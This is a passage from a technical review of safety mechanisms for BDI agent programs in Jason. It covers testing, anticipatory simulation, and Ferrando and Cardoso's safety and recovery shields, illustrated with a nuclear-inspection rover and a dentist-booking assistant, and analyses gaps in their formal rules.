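On a small Jason system, tests that satisfied a combination of existing coverage criteria still failed to detect some of the altered programs. Tests can fail to reveal a missing guard even if they run every plan and every step. If the radiation is low in every test, the rover behaves the same way with or without the guard that checks it.

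A program can also be wrong because its author misunderstands the language. Huang covers this in a thesis on semantic mutation, which changes the rules for interpreting a program without changing its text. He proposes rule changes for Jason, GOAL and 2APL, and finds that those for Jason can represent real misunderstandings. For instance, a programmer used to JACK might expect Jason to try the ramp automatically and so write no failure plan. The code would be what the programmer meant to write, but the rover would abandon the inspection at the first blocked corridor.

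Better testing tools may help programmers detect failures. *Automating failure detection in cognitive agent programs* (2018) presents test templates for GOAL and evaluates them using test files and questionnaires from 94 novice programmers. The templates make tests easier to write, but programmers still have to think of including high radiation in a test.

### Letting the agent look ahead

Some researchers want the agent to find problems that its developer did not foresee. Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, start with an agent that crosses a grid by always moving to the neighbouring square nearest its destination. This works on the open ground the developer had imagined. If a wall is in the way, the agent keeps stepping right and then left, and never gets past it.

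A modified Jason interpreter copies the agent before choosing a plan and runs the copy in a simulator. The copy always takes the programmer's preferred option, so the simulator computes only one future, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to that future's length. If the copy returns to a square it has already visited, the agent is about to enter a loop. The interpreter then posts a failure event, and the programmer's failure plan can start a search for a detour. The search uses only moves that the programmer's plans allow, and it ends at a point from which the preferred moves lead to the destination.

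The results for a straight wall were:

| Method | Arrives? | States visited in simulation | Actions taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no prediction | no | none | endless |
| prediction only | no, declines the goal | 10 | 0 |
| detour as early as possible | yes | 8,414 | 15 |
| detour as late as possible | yes | 2,578 | 19 |

The developer's knowledge still helps. On a harder map with an H-shaped wall, excluding moves that led away from the destination cut the number of states visited by about 35%.

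The design also lets developers define other problems, such as a missed deadline or an undesirable state. For example, a rover could reject a route that passes through high radiation in the simulation. But the Jason implementation checks only for loops, so the experiments don't show how well the method would prevent harm.

It also performed badly in some changing environments. Hübner and colleagues made walls appear and disappear at random, and had the agent stop simulating when its certainty about the future fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and a wall changing in about one cycle in ten, the agent spent so long searching that it crossed in time in only 30% of runs. They recommend a threshold of about 0.3 there. The agent also perceives nothing while it searches, so in their example, a rover could not respond to a radiation alarm during a ten-minute search. They suggest running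 the search in parallel, but have not yet done so.

A more basic difficulty is that the developer has to supply the simulator. In the static experiments, the simulator modelled the grid perfectly, including the wall that the plans' developer had failed to imagine. If the same person writes both the plans and the simulator, they may leave the wall out of both.

Barkan and Kaminka's approach in *Robots Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes* requires less information about the world. Their example is a Mars rover that visits three sites and uses its drill only at the last. If the drill breaks on the way to the first site, most BDI systems will not detect the problem until the rover reaches the third.

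The paper's algorithm needs a list of the beliefs each behaviour might change, but not their new values. It explores the possible future runs, marks those beliefs as unknown, and removes any branch of the plan that it can show the robot cannot choose. If no behaviour can change the belief that the drill is broken, the algorithm can rule out drilling immediately. If some behaviour might repair the drill, the outcome is uncertain and drilling stays in the plan.

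The method requires a search that grows faster than exponentially in the general case. Barkan and Kaminka propose ways to prune it, and their experiments took about 4,000 hours of processor time. The method can also detect only that a future step will be impossible, so it would miss a step that is possible but dangerous, such as driving through a radioactive corridor.

### How much to leave to the programmer

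There is good reason to leave safeguards to programmers. The programmer chose the guard value of 60 based on how fast radiation rises in this building and how quickly this rover can retreat, and a general-purpose interpreter lacks this information.

Programmers also know which actions are irreversible. If a rover injects sealant into a leaking barrel and the confirmation gets lost, the interpreter may treat the action as failed. An automatic retry would run another plan, which might inject more sealant and burst the barrel. A programmer can write a failure plan that inspects the barrel first.

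The right response to danger also varies. A rover that encounters high radiation might retreat, wait, or call an operator, depending on what it is carrying and where it is. Sometimes an agent should fail, like the traffic controller with the blocked bridge. An interpreter that always looks for another way to achieve the goal may keep trying when it should stop.

These arguments strongly support letting the programmer define the danger and choose the response. They give much weaker support for having the programmer insert every check by hand, which is repetitive and takes no special knowledge once the danger is defined. The 62-action program from the path counts has 42 plans. If each needs a guard, and the programmer has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one faulty guard is 1 − 0.99⁴², or about 34%. The 1% is illustrative, since the student programs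 give no error rate for experts. But the student programs do show that a program can be a few small edits from correct and still fail, and the mutation results show that tests that look thorough can miss such faults.

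## Safety shields that check each step of a plan

With a safety shield, the programmer still defines what is unsafe, but software inserts the checks. The programmer writes a temporal formula above a plan, and a monitor built from that formula checks each step before the agent takes it. If a step would violate the formula, the shield blocks it and the plan fails. The agent then undoes what the plan has done so far and tries another plan for the same goal. Ferrando and Cardoso outlined this design in 2022, comparing a shield to a sandbox around the agent's plans, and published the full version a year later.

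The formula goes in an annotation, a label that Jason allows on any plan:

```
@shield1[φ]
+!g : context <- step1; step2; step3.
```

The standard interpreter ignores such labels, so shields require changing either the interpreter or the program. Ferrando and Cardoso define the interpreter change on paper and have implemented the program change.

### Attaching and removing a shield

In the changed interpreter, a shield has four parts, written ⟨σ, φ, i, ids⟩:

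- σ is the trace of the shielded plan so far, made up of actions, belief changes and new goals.
- φ is the formula. The prototype uses LTL, but the design does not depend on it.
- i is the intention stack as it was before the shielded plan joined it.
- ids is a list of the plans that the agent has already tried. The 2022 version had no such list.

An ordinary interpreter stores a set of intentions. The changed one stores a set of pairs ⟨i, S⟩, where S is the set of shields on intention i. Suppose that plan P has a shield s₁ and posts a subgoal, and that the interpreter answers the subgoal with plan Q, which has a shield s₂:

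| Moment | Intention stack | Active shields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P starts | P | s₁ |
| Q starts | P, Q | s₁, s₂ |
| Q finishes | P | s₁ |
| P finishes | empty | none |

When Q starts, s₂ stores the stack as it was, with only P on it. While Q runs, each of its steps must satisfy both formulas. When Q finishes, the stack matches the stored one again, so the interpreter removes s₂. If Q had no annotation, s₁ would still check its steps.

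A shield checks only the steps in its own intention stack. If a second intention also drives the rover, that intention's steps go unchecked unless its plans have their own shields.

### Blocking a step

The interpreter checks new goals while it is choosing a plan for them. Ferrando and Cardoso add two conditions to the function that collects the relevant plans. In words, the new version is:

RelPlans(ps, te, S) = the plans in ps whose trigger matches te, provided that σ followed by te satisfies φ for every shield in S, and leaving out any plan already tried at this point in the stack

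If the new goal would violate a formula, the set is empty. The agent then has no plan for the goal, and Jason treats the goal as failed.

Actions need a separate check, because the agent takes them without choosing a plan. The rule for executing an action *a* now has two cases:

1. If σ followed by *a* satisfies φ for every shield, the agent takes the action and adds it to each shield's trace.
2. If it violates φ for at least one shield, the agent discards the action and posts a failure event, `-!g`, for the goal of the plan that called it.

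This is the same event that an ordinary failed action produces, so the design can use Jason's existing machinery for failures.

The published rules have two gaps. First, the rule that starts the recovery applies only if some shield's trace violates its formula, but a blocked action never enters the trace, so the trace still satisfies the formula. Read literally, the rules would never start the recovery. Second, no rule makes a plan fail because of a belief change, even though the rover's formula is about beliefs. The prototype closes both gaps by recording each violation for its failure plan to test and by checking belief changes in the body of a plan just as it checks actions.

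### Restore and retry

Ferrando and Cardoso divide the recovery into two stages, restore and retry. To restore the earlier situation, the agent goes backwards through the trace and does the opposite of each event. For a trace of *n* events, the list of commands is:

restore(σ) = [ opposite(σₙ), …, opposite(σ₂), opposite(σ₁) ]

The order of the agent's actions matters. If the agent has followed a plan to close the camera's shutter and enter a radioactive cell, it must leave the cell before it opens the shutter.

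The agent can undo belief changes automatically, since the opposite of adding a belief is removing it, but the developer has to supply a list of opposites for actions. The agent also needs to know what each action changed, either from the environment or from a specification of the action, which BDI languages seldom have. It undoes only what the shielded plan did, so changes that other plans or agents made in the meantime remain.

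Some actions cannot be undone. Ferrando and Cardoso write that the only side effect is that the agent may have fewer ways left to reach its goal. That is too optimistic, since a second plan might repeat an irreversible step, such as injecting sealant into a barrel. In their 2025 paper, they write more cautiously that the effects of actions are often irreversible and hard to predict, and they limit the new shields to beliefs and goals.

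To retry, the agent posts the goal again. To avoid an endless loop, the interpreter excludes any plan it has already used for this goal. It tracks each use by plan and stack depth, because a plan may legitimately post its own goal again. For example, a patrol plan at depth 2, on top of a copy of itself, is a new lap, while the same plan back at depth 1 is a repeat of a failed attempt. When no untried plan is left, the goal fails, and any failure plan the developer wrote takes over.

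### The rover's first route

Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate all this on the nuclear inspection rover. It starts at waypoint 1 and has to inspect barrels at waypoints 1 and 3. The short route between them goes through waypoint 2, and the long route through waypoint 4. Slightly simplified, and with comments added after the slashes, the program is:

```
@shield1["always +rad(low)"]
+!inspect_plant : fast        // short route
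   <- !inspect(wp1);          // first barrel
      move_to(wp2, R2);       // drive, then measure
      -rad(R2);  +rad(R2);    // record the reading
      move_to(wp3, R3);       // drive, then measure
      -rad(R3);  +rad(R3);    // record the reading
      !inspect(wp3).          // second barrel

+!inspect_plant : true        // long route
   <- !inspect(wp1);          // first barrel
      move_to(wp4, R4);       // drive, then measure
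      -rad(R4);  +rad(R4);    // record the reading
      move_to(wp3, R3);       // drive, then measure
      -rad(R3);  +rad(R3);    // record the reading
      !inspect(wp3).          // second barrel

+!inspect(WP) : true <- inspect_barrel(WP, Result).
```

The action `move_to(wp2, R2)` drives the rover to waypoint 2 and returns the radiation level there as R2. The agent then removes any matching reading from its beliefs before adding the new one, so that a repeated reading still counts as an event.

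The prototype turns the annotation into code. It adds one command at the start of the plan to switch the shield on, another at the end to switch it off, and a check before each step. The drive to waypoint 2 becomes:

```
update_shields(move_to(wp2,R2));  move_to(wp2,R2);
update_shields(-rad(R2));         -rad(R2);
update_shields(+rad(R2));         +rad(R2);
```

Suppose radiation is high at waypoint 2. The first check passes because R2 has no value until the rover arrives. The rover drives to waypoint 2, and its sensor returns "high". The second check also passes, but the third fails, so the plan fails. The rover goes back to waypoint 1 and tries the long route.

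The shield therefore checked every step in advance and still let the rover drive into high radiation, although it prevented the next move, to waypoint 3. How much exposure this prevents depends on the building, because the rover has to leave waypoint 2 anyway, and going back helps only if that route is safer than going on.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions a runtime enforcement mechanism can control from those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) divides the controllable actions further, since a monitor may be able to block an event but not add one, or the reverse. A shield can block a drive, but it can only observe radiation, so a formula that requires every radiation reading to be low depends on something the shield cannot control.

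The shield does block `+rad(high)`, the step that records the reading. The agent therefore never believes that radiation is high at waypoint 2, so a plan triggered by that belief, such as one that alerts the staff, will not run. If the high reading comes at waypoint 3 instead, the agent still has the belief `rad(low)` from waypoint 2 while the rover stands in high radiation.

To send the rover back to waypoint 1, the developer's list of opposites also needs a way to look up where the rover came from, because the command `move_to(wp2, R2)` does not mention waypoint 1. Ferrando and Cardoso say that the move is the only command to undo, but under their formula `-rad(high)` must be undone too, because the agent has also executed it. Its opposite is `+rad(high)`, which would add the belief that the shield had just kept out. The agent did not hold that belief when `-rad(high)` ran, so the command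 removed nothing. A correct implementation therefore has to record what changed, not just which commands ran.

### What protects the second route

Only the first plan has an annotation, but in theory the shield probably also checks the rover on the long route. The shield includes the list of tried plans, so it has to stay on the intention while the agent chooses again, and it would then check the new plan too. However, the prototype, as Ferrando and Cardoso describe it, adds checks only to annotated plans, so the second plan's steps never reach the shield, even if it stays active.

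The difference shows when the first route is not the only dangerous one:

| High radiation at | First plan, with shield | Second plan, no checks | Second plan, with its own shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| waypoint 2 | turns back at 2 | goes through 4 and finishes | the same |
| waypoints 2 and 4 | turns back at 2 | drives on through 4 and finishes | turns back at 4 and gives up |
| waypoint 3 | turns back at 3 | enters 3 again and inspects the barrel | enters 3 again, turns back and gives up |

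Annotating both plans fixes the second case. In the third, the rover enters the same dangerous place twice even with both shields, because both routes end there and the agent keeps no record of the first visit. The second plan also starts by inspecting waypoint 1 again. Here that only takes extra time, but repeating the first steps of a plan can sometimes do harm.

The same question applies to subplans. In theory, a shield covers every subplan of its plan, but the description of the prototype mentions checks only in the body of the annotated plan itself. This makes little difference for the rover, since `inspect` contains a single action. In a larger program, most of the dangerous steps may be in subplans several levels down.

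### Which events the formula covers

The formula "always +rad(low)" can be read in more than one way. A trace contains every event in the plan, including goals and moves. If the formula applies to all of them, every event must be a low radiation reading, so the inspection of waypoint 1 already violates it and the rover would never move.

Ferrando and Cardoso clearly intend instead that every reading be low. One way to get this is to send the monitor only the readings. *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems* (2014) does this by giving each monitor an alphabet of relevant events and letting all others pass. Another way is to forbid the bad event instead of requiring the good one, as in "never +rad(high)". Ferrando and Cardoso use this form in 2025 for an assistant that books a dentist's appointment, with the property `globally(not +blocked(Time))`.

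The two repairs are not equivalent. Suppose that the sensor can also return "unknown":

| Interpretation | An inspection or a move | A reading of "unknown" | A reading of "high" | No reading at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every event is a low reading | violation | violation | violation | no violation |
| every reading is low | allowed | violation | violation | no violation |
| no event is a high reading | allowed | allowed | violation | no violation |

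Of the three rows that would let the rover work, the second is the safest. None of the three detects a sensor that returns nothing, because a missing event does not appear in the trace.

A better property would be about driving, which the shield can control:

```
G ( +rad(high) → (¬advance W +rad(low)) )
```

W is "weak until", which is like "until" except that the awaited event may never happen. The formula means that after a high reading, the rover does not advance unless it first gets a low one. It lets the agent record the high reading, so that other plans can respond to it, and blocks the next move forward. It doesn't prevent the first exposure either, but it is only meant to restrict moves after a high reading.

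### Checking an inspection against the radiation

In a second version of the example, Ferrando and Cardoso put another shield on the `inspect` plan, with the "until" formula that checks the radiation sensor against the visual inspection. Shortened, with "ok" and "leakage" as the possible results of an inspection, the formula is:

```
(low U ok)  or  (high U leakage)
```

They use the formula to show that shields support all of LTL, but like other "until" formulas, it is not purely a safety property. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that any property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Here the safety part is the same formula with W (weak until) in place of U, and the liveness part is that the inspection eventually produces a result. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) proves that joining two safety properties with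 weak until gives another safety property.

A shield can enforce only the safety part of a formula. If a plan ends without a required inspection, no step has violated the formula, and the agent switches the shield off even though the inspection never happened.

A more immediate problem is that this shield accepts both inspection results whatever the radiation is. Its trace is empty when the `inspect` plan begins, and that plan contains one action and no radiation reading, so the first relevant event is the result of the inspection. An "ok" result makes the left half of the formula true at once, and a "leakage" result does the same for the right half. Like the level in `move_to`, the result is also unknown when the shield runs its check before the action.

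Suppose that the programmer corrects this by taking a reading inside the `inspect` plan and letting the monitor see the result. Both shields are then active during an inspection:

| Reading | Result | Shield on the main plan | Shield on `inspect` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | ok | satisfied | satisfied |
| low | leakage | satisfied | violated |
| high | ok | violated | violated |
| high | leakage | violated | satisfied |

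The rover's purpose is to find leaks, but its plan would fail whenever it found one. Each formula is reasonable alone, but they conflict when both are in force, as with the rules for aircraft turning near an aerodrome. The driving property from the previous section would help here because it doesn't forbid a high reading.

The record of tried plans can also cause trouble. The main plan calls `inspect` once for each of the two barrels, both times at the same depth. In the published code, an annotated plan adds itself to the record as soon as it starts, and the code does not show how that entry is deleted after the plan succeeds. Unless something deletes it, the agent will treat the second inspection as a repeat of the first and refuse to start it.

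### Shields in reinforcement learning

Ferrando and Cardoso took the idea of shields from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They say that shields in reinforcement learning reduce the reward for commands that violate the property and do not handle failures, but the two papers they cite describe shields differently.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put the shield either before the learner, where it removes unsafe actions from the list of options, or after the learner, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. They state that the shield does not have to alter the reward. When it replaces an action, the developer can choose whether to penalise the learner for its original choice. They add that a penalty does not guarantee that the learner will give up unsafe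 actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) fits the description better, but only in part. It extends the method to several agents that act at once. Its shield replaces an unsafe combination of actions, changing as few agents' actions as it can, and gives a fixed penalty to each agent whose action it changed. The agents' safety comes from the replacement. In the experiments, rewards alone did not guarantee that the agents avoided collisions.

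These shields respond to failures by immediately substituting a safe action. A BDI shield instead blocks the step and returns the goal to the agent, which can look for a different plan. Ferrando and Cardoso are right that this depends on having explicit goals and plans, which a learned policy usually lacks.

The larger difference is how far ahead the two kinds of shield check. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs in advance, as the solution to a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe forever afterwards. In one of their examples, a water tank holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres.

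A shield that checks only the next step would let the valve open at 95 litres. With full inflow and no outflow, the level would be 97 litres after one second and 99 after two. No step would then be allowed, because keeping the valve open would overflow the tank and closing it would break the three-second rule. Ferrando and Cardoso's shields can reach the same kind of dead end, because they test whether a step violates the formula, not whether it makes a later violation unavoidable.

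Looking ahead requires a model of the environment, which can be coarse but must include everything the environment might do that affects safety. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues find that the computation needed for a single shield covering all agents grows exponentially with the number of agents. More recent work makes shields easier to build but still requires a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training, but its environments are grid worlds whose rules are already in software. According to a lecture abstract from the conference ECOOP (2026), the central assumption of shielding is an accurate world model.

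For a rover in a damaged nuclear plant, such a model may not exist. If any unvisited waypoint could have high radiation, a shield that looks ahead would have to forbid every move. To prevent the first exposure, the rover needs radiation data before it moves, from a map, a fixed detector or a sensor with a longer range. If that data is available, the programmer can make the plan check it before the move, and an ordinary BDI shield will then block an unsafe drive in time.

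### What the checks cost

Ferrando and Cardoso measured how long it takes to insert the checks and how much the checks slow the agent down. The checks are inserted once, before the agent starts. Insertion time grew in proportion to the number of plans and was less than half a second for about 1,000 plans.

To measure the effect on a running agent, they used three arrangements of plans:

| Arrangement | What varied | Result |
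| --- | --- | --- |
| one plan, with no commands, half of them or all of them shielded | number of commands | the extra time is noticeable and grows linearly |
| several plans side by side, each with 50 commands and a shield | number of plans | the extra time is noticeable and grows linearly |
| plans nested inside one another, each with a shield | depth of nesting | the slowest case |

The growth is linear because the monitor takes constant time per command. Nesting is slower because a command must satisfy the shields of all the plans beneath it in the stack. With ten nested plans of 50 commands each, each command needs one check in the outermost plan, two in the next, and ten in the innermost. That makes 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2,750 checks, compared with 500 for ten plans side by side. Ferrando and Cardoso consider a shield at every level unlikely in practice. They also suspect that the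 prototype could be faster, because a single software component handles all of an agent's shields, and they would like to give each shield its own.

These tests used stub actions in place of real ones, so they measure the delay that checking adds but not how much that delay matters in practice. A delay that is large compared with a stub action may be negligible compared with a 30-second drive, though it might not be in a fast control loop. The rover served as a worked example, and Ferrando and Cardoso report no trial on a physical robot. They also did not measure how often shields prevent harm, how often the recovery succeeds, or whether programmers make fewer mistakes with shields than with handwritten checks.

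### How much of the safeguard is built in

In the formal version, shields are part of the reasoning cycle. The prototype rewrites the agent program instead, because changing the source code of Jason's interpreter would be invasive. Ferrando and Cardoso consider rewriting less suitable in the long run, but their 2025 prototype still does it, using a Python script. The rewritten program runs on a standard version of Jason, but the checks cover only the plans that went through the script. Jason agents can send one another new plans in messages, and these plans have no checks in them.

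Several parts of the safeguard remain with the developer in either version:

| Part | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| which plans have a shield | the developer |
| the formula | the developer |
| the opposite of each action | the developer |
| the monitor | LamaConv, a Java library, builds it from the formula |
| the check before each step | the interpreter or the rewriting script |
| undoing belief changes | automatic |
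| choosing an untried plan | automatic, if the developer has written one |

Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that a programmer could get the same behaviour from the rover without shields. They argue, however, that the programmer would have to write a check before every action and belief change in every plan, and rewrite all the checks if the requirement changed. With a shield, the programmer only has to change the formula.

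Shields could make mistakes much less likely. At an illustrative error rate of 1% per guard, handwriting guards in all 42 plans of the 62-action program gives about a 34% chance of at least one faulty guard. If a shield covers all subplans, as in the formal version, annotating the two plans for the top goal protects the whole program. At the same error rate, the chance that at least one of those annotations is wrong is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the developer has to annotate every plan, as the description of the prototype suggests, they could forget any of 42 annotations, and the shields are nested three deep.

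Shields leave fewer places to make a mistake, but each mistake affects more of the program. If a formula permits "unknown" readings, it permits them throughout the program, whereas a missing guard leaves only one plan unprotected. Reviewing one formula is easier than reviewing 42 guards, but someone still has to do it and check the annotations. The published rover program has two plans for its main goal but a shield on only one.

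## Suspending a plan when other agents interfere

The shield that Ferrando and Cardoso designed in 2023 receives only the events in its own intention stack, so it can't respond to anything another plan or agent does. Their 2025 example is an assistant that books a dentist's appointment. The user asks for 15:00, and the assistant sends the request to the dentist and waits for confirmation. Then the user tells the assistant that 15:00 is no longer free. That message isn't a step of the booking plan, so the 2023 shield would let the plan continue. The plan's context condition requires the time to be free, but the interpreter tested it before the plan started.

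In the 2025 version, Ferrando and Cardoso send each shield the events from all of the agent's plans, along with changes that other agents cause. They also suspend a plan that violates its formula instead of making it fail. The plan resumes where it stopped once it is safe to continue, so the agent doesn't give up a goal or look for another plan because of a problem that may soon pass.

A shield can observe a radiation reading or a message from the user, but it cannot block either. A monitor may need a different strategy for such outside events, according to *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022).

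### An extra step in the reasoning cycle

The new interpreter keeps a separate set of suspended intentions and never runs a step from it. The reasoning cycle changes as follows:

1. When the interpreter has chosen a plan for an event, it adds the event to the trace of every shield on every intention, suspended or not.
2. When a goal fails in an intention and the trace of one of its shields violates the formula, the interpreter moves the intention to the suspended set.
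3. Before selecting an intention to run, the interpreter goes through the suspended ones and moves back any that may resume.

As written, the first rule passes an event to the shields only if the agent has an applicable plan for it. The assistant's published code has no plan for a newly blocked time, so its shield would never receive that event. The prototype does detect the event, so it must collect events in some other way. Updating the shields as soon as the interpreter selects an event, before it looks for a plan, would fix the rule.

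Programmers have a simpler tool if the interference comes only from the agent's own plans. Jason lets them label a plan `atomic`, and no other intention runs until it finishes. The label doesn't affect other agents, though, and an atomic plan that waits for a dentist would hold up all the assistant's other tasks.

### Holding back a step until it is safe

Suspension works well when the plan's own next step is what would violate the formula. Ferrando and Cardoso show this with abstract symbols, but a rover at a door that another agent operates fits the same pattern:

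```
G ( +at_door → X +door_open )
```

The rover's plan records `at_door` and then posts the subgoal `!enter`. If the door is still closed, `+!enter` would be the next event and would violate the formula. The interpreter withholds it and suspends the intention until the other agent opens the door:

```
+!inspect, +at_door, (suspend), +door_open, (resume), +!enter
```

The finished trace satisfies the formula because `+!enter` did not enter too early. The rover lost a little time, and the programmer wrote no code for waiting.

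The "next" operator is fragile, however, now that every shield receives every event. If a new battery reading arrives before the door opens, the event after `+at_door` is the battery reading, and the trace violates the formula although nothing has gone wrong. Weak until avoids this:

```
G ( +at_door → (¬+!enter W +door_open) )
```

To enforce this formula by suspension, the interpreter should test the trace with the withheld step added. It would suspend the intention while σ followed by `+!enter` violates φ, and resume it when that is no longer so. The published rule tests σ alone. Since σ never violates this formula, the subgoal would simply fail. (Even with the "next" formula, the published rule works only if a promise still open at the end of the trace counts as broken.)

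### Working out what has to be reversed

An outside event has already happened by the time a shield receives it. For these cases, Ferrando and Cardoso introduce the *recovery shield*, a monitor that decides when the suspended intention may resume. The programmer doesn't write its formula. The interpreter generates it from the trace σ₁, …, σₙ:

1. Find the first event σⱼ at which the trace violates φ.
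2. For σⱼ and each later event, require that the opposite event eventually occurs.
3. Join these requirements with "and" to get the recovery condition ψ.

```
ψ = gen(σⱼ) ∧ gen(σⱼ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ gen(σₙ)
```

| Event | Requirement, gen(event) |
| --- | --- |
| belief added, +b | F(−b) |
| belief removed, −b | F(+b) |
| goal added, +!g | F(−!g) |
| goal removed, −!g | F(+!g) |

The booking plan has the annotation `globally(not +blocked(Time))`, and Time becomes 15 when the plan starts. After the user's message, the trace is

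```
+!book_dentist(15), +blocked(15)
```

The second event is both the first violation and the last event, so ψ = F(−blocked(15)). In the run Ferrando and Cardoso describe, the user had planned to go to the cinema with a friend, who cancels. The user withdraws the block, and the assistant resumes the plan and reports that the booking succeeded.

The condition covers later events because other plans keep adding to the trace between the violation and the suspension. Some of those events may be harmless, but the condition still requires their reversal. If the dentist's confirmation had entered the trace just after the block, ψ would have been F(−blocked(15)) ∧ F(−dentist_confirmation), and the assistant would have waited for the dentist to withdraw the confirmation.

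Goals cause a further problem, because Jason posts `-!g` when a goal fails but not when it succeeds. Ferrando and Cardoso's second example is a plan to book a 10:00 blood glucose test, which requires fasting. They want to rule out breakfast before 11:00, but their formula forbids the goal `+!book_breakfast` altogether. Suppose another of the agent's plans books a breakfast for the following week. The shield suspends the glucose plan, and the recovery condition is `F(-!book_breakfast)`. If the breakfast booking succeeds, Jason never posts that event, and the agent never books the test.

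### A violated safety property stays violated

When ψ holds, the interpreter puts the intention back with its old safety shields. It restores their old traces too, and appends whatever happened during the suspension. Ferrando and Cardoso do this so that the shields can detect any new problem that arose in the meantime. For the assistant, the restored trace is

```
+!book_dentist(15), +blocked(15), −blocked(15)
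```

The formula requires that `+blocked(15)` never occurs. It has occurred, so the trace still violates the formula, whatever follows.

Ferrando and Cardoso claim that the recovery condition is sound, meaning that the trace complies with φ again once ψ holds. They omit the proof for lack of space. But once a trace has violated a safety property, no continuation can repair it, so no recovery condition could be sound in this sense. Their own abstract example has the same trouble. The formula there is G(+b → X +!g), and two outside events, +c and −d, arrive after +b. The recovery condition is F(−c) ∧ F(+d), and the final trace is

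```
+!t, +b, +c, −d, −c, +d, +!g
```

The event after +b is still +c.

Followed literally, the rules would suspend the plan again. If the booking plan still had a subgoal to post, the shield would reject it, because every extension of the trace violates the formula. The goal would fail, and the interpreter would generate a new condition, starting again from the second event:

```
F(−blocked(15)) ∧ F(+blocked(15))
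```

The user would have to block 15:00 and then free it before the assistant could continue, and the next subgoal would suspend the plan again.

The prototype checks every command, yet the plan in the reported run finishes. The prototype must therefore reset the monitor when the plan resumes or ignore the old violation, but the paper doesn't mention either.

A reset also erases the record of what the plan has already done. For example, the glucose formula forbids other appointments until the agent adopts the goal of booking the test. If the interpreter reset the monitor after that point, the agent could make no other appointments until it adopted that goal again.

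It would be better to write the formula about the plan's own next step, as with the door:

```
G ( +blocked(T) → (¬+!commit(T) W −blocked(T)) )
```

Committing to a blocked time would violate this formula, but the block itself doesn't. The interpreter can withhold the commitment until the user frees the time. The trace then contains no violation, so there is nothing to reset and no need for a recovery shield.

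Jadex gets a similar effect without traces, according to *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008). It suspends a goal when its context becomes false and lets the agent resume it when the context is true again. Jadex checks only the current context, so a past violation can't make the check fail. Suspending a goal also ends its plans, so the agent can't resume them where it left off.

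### What the suspension prevented

The delays in the published code make it possible to reconstruct the dentist example second by second:

| Time | Event | Booking plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | the user asks for 15:00 | sends the request to the dentist and starts waiting |
| 1 s | the user reports that 15:00 is blocked | suspended |
| just after 1 s | the dentist confirms the appointment | suspended |
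| 6 s | the user withdraws the block | resumes and prints "Booking successful!" |

The assistant sent the request before the user blocked the time, so the dentist has an appointment at 15:00 throughout. The suspension only delays the message to the user. If the friend had not cancelled, the plan would have stayed suspended, and the user would have gone to the cinema without learning that the booking had gone through, while the dentist waited.

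The plan's waiting step adds a risk. Thangarajah and colleagues propose that suspending a plan should switch off any wait in it. In this run, the assistant would then miss the dentist's confirmation and, after resuming, wait for another that the dentist has no reason to send. Waits in Jason can have a time limit, according to the documentation page *Class wait*, but the booking plan doesn't set one.

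The assistant needed to cancel the request at the moment of suspension. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) lets the programmer attach code to a plan for this purpose. Its example is also a personal assistant, which has already asked a manager to clear a paper for publication when the user puts the paper on hold. The plan's *suspend method* cancels the clearance request, and its *resume method* sends the request again if the user returns to the paper. Jason can suspend and resume goals but has no such methods.

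Harland and colleagues deliberately leave aside when an agent should suspend a task and concentrate on what it should do once it has decided to. In the shield design, the safety shield determines when the plan stops and the recovery shield determines when it may restart, but neither runs any clean-up code. The two designs combined could have handled the cinema case, with the programmer supplying the cancellation and the safety shield triggering it.

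Alternatively, the programmer could split the booking into two steps, so that the assistant first asks the dentist whether 15:00 is available and then posts the goal `!commit(15)`. The formula about `+!commit` then stops the booking if a block arrives between the two steps, but a block that arrives after the commitment still requires a cancellation.

### Reversed events and lasting consequences

Removing a belief doesn't undo changes that happened while it was true. If a fire door closes in front of a rover and later reopens, the recovery condition holds, but the corridor behind the door may now be full of smoke.

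For the rover's radiation sensor, the generated condition could be dangerous. Suppose the safety formula is `globally(not +rad(high))` and `rad(high)` comes directly from the sensor. After a high reading, the recovery condition is F(−rad(high)). In Jason, a perceptual belief disappears when the agent stops perceiving it. If the radiation destroys the sensor, `rad(high)` disappears, the condition holds, and the rover drives on. A programmer could require the positive event `+rad(low)` instead, but the generator uses only the opposites in its table.

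The generated condition can also hold while the danger remains. Suppose that smoke and then heat appeared after a plan started, so that ψ = F(−smoke) ∧ F(−heat). If the smoke clears, returns, and is still there when the heat drops, ψ is satisfied even though there is still smoke. A monitor could detect the second appearance of smoke from the restored trace, but only if it can distinguish it from the first violation.

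Thangarajah and colleagues are more careful about resuming. They attach a *reconsideration condition* to a suspended task. When the condition becomes true, the agent resumes the task by default, but the developer can have it keep the task suspended, abort it, or choose a different plan. Before a plan resumes, the interpreter also tests the plan's in-conditions, which must hold for as long as it runs. If one is false, the agent aborts the plan and tries alternatives. The recovery-shield rules have no such test, so the agent could resume a dentist booking when 15:00 is free again, even though the user may have booked a different dentist by then.

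### Agents that wait for each other

A plan can stay suspended forever if nothing can reverse the outside event that interrupted it, such as a barrel bursting. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that a suitable recovery condition may not exist. Their rules set no time limit after which a suspended plan fails, so the agent would not try another plan for the same goal.

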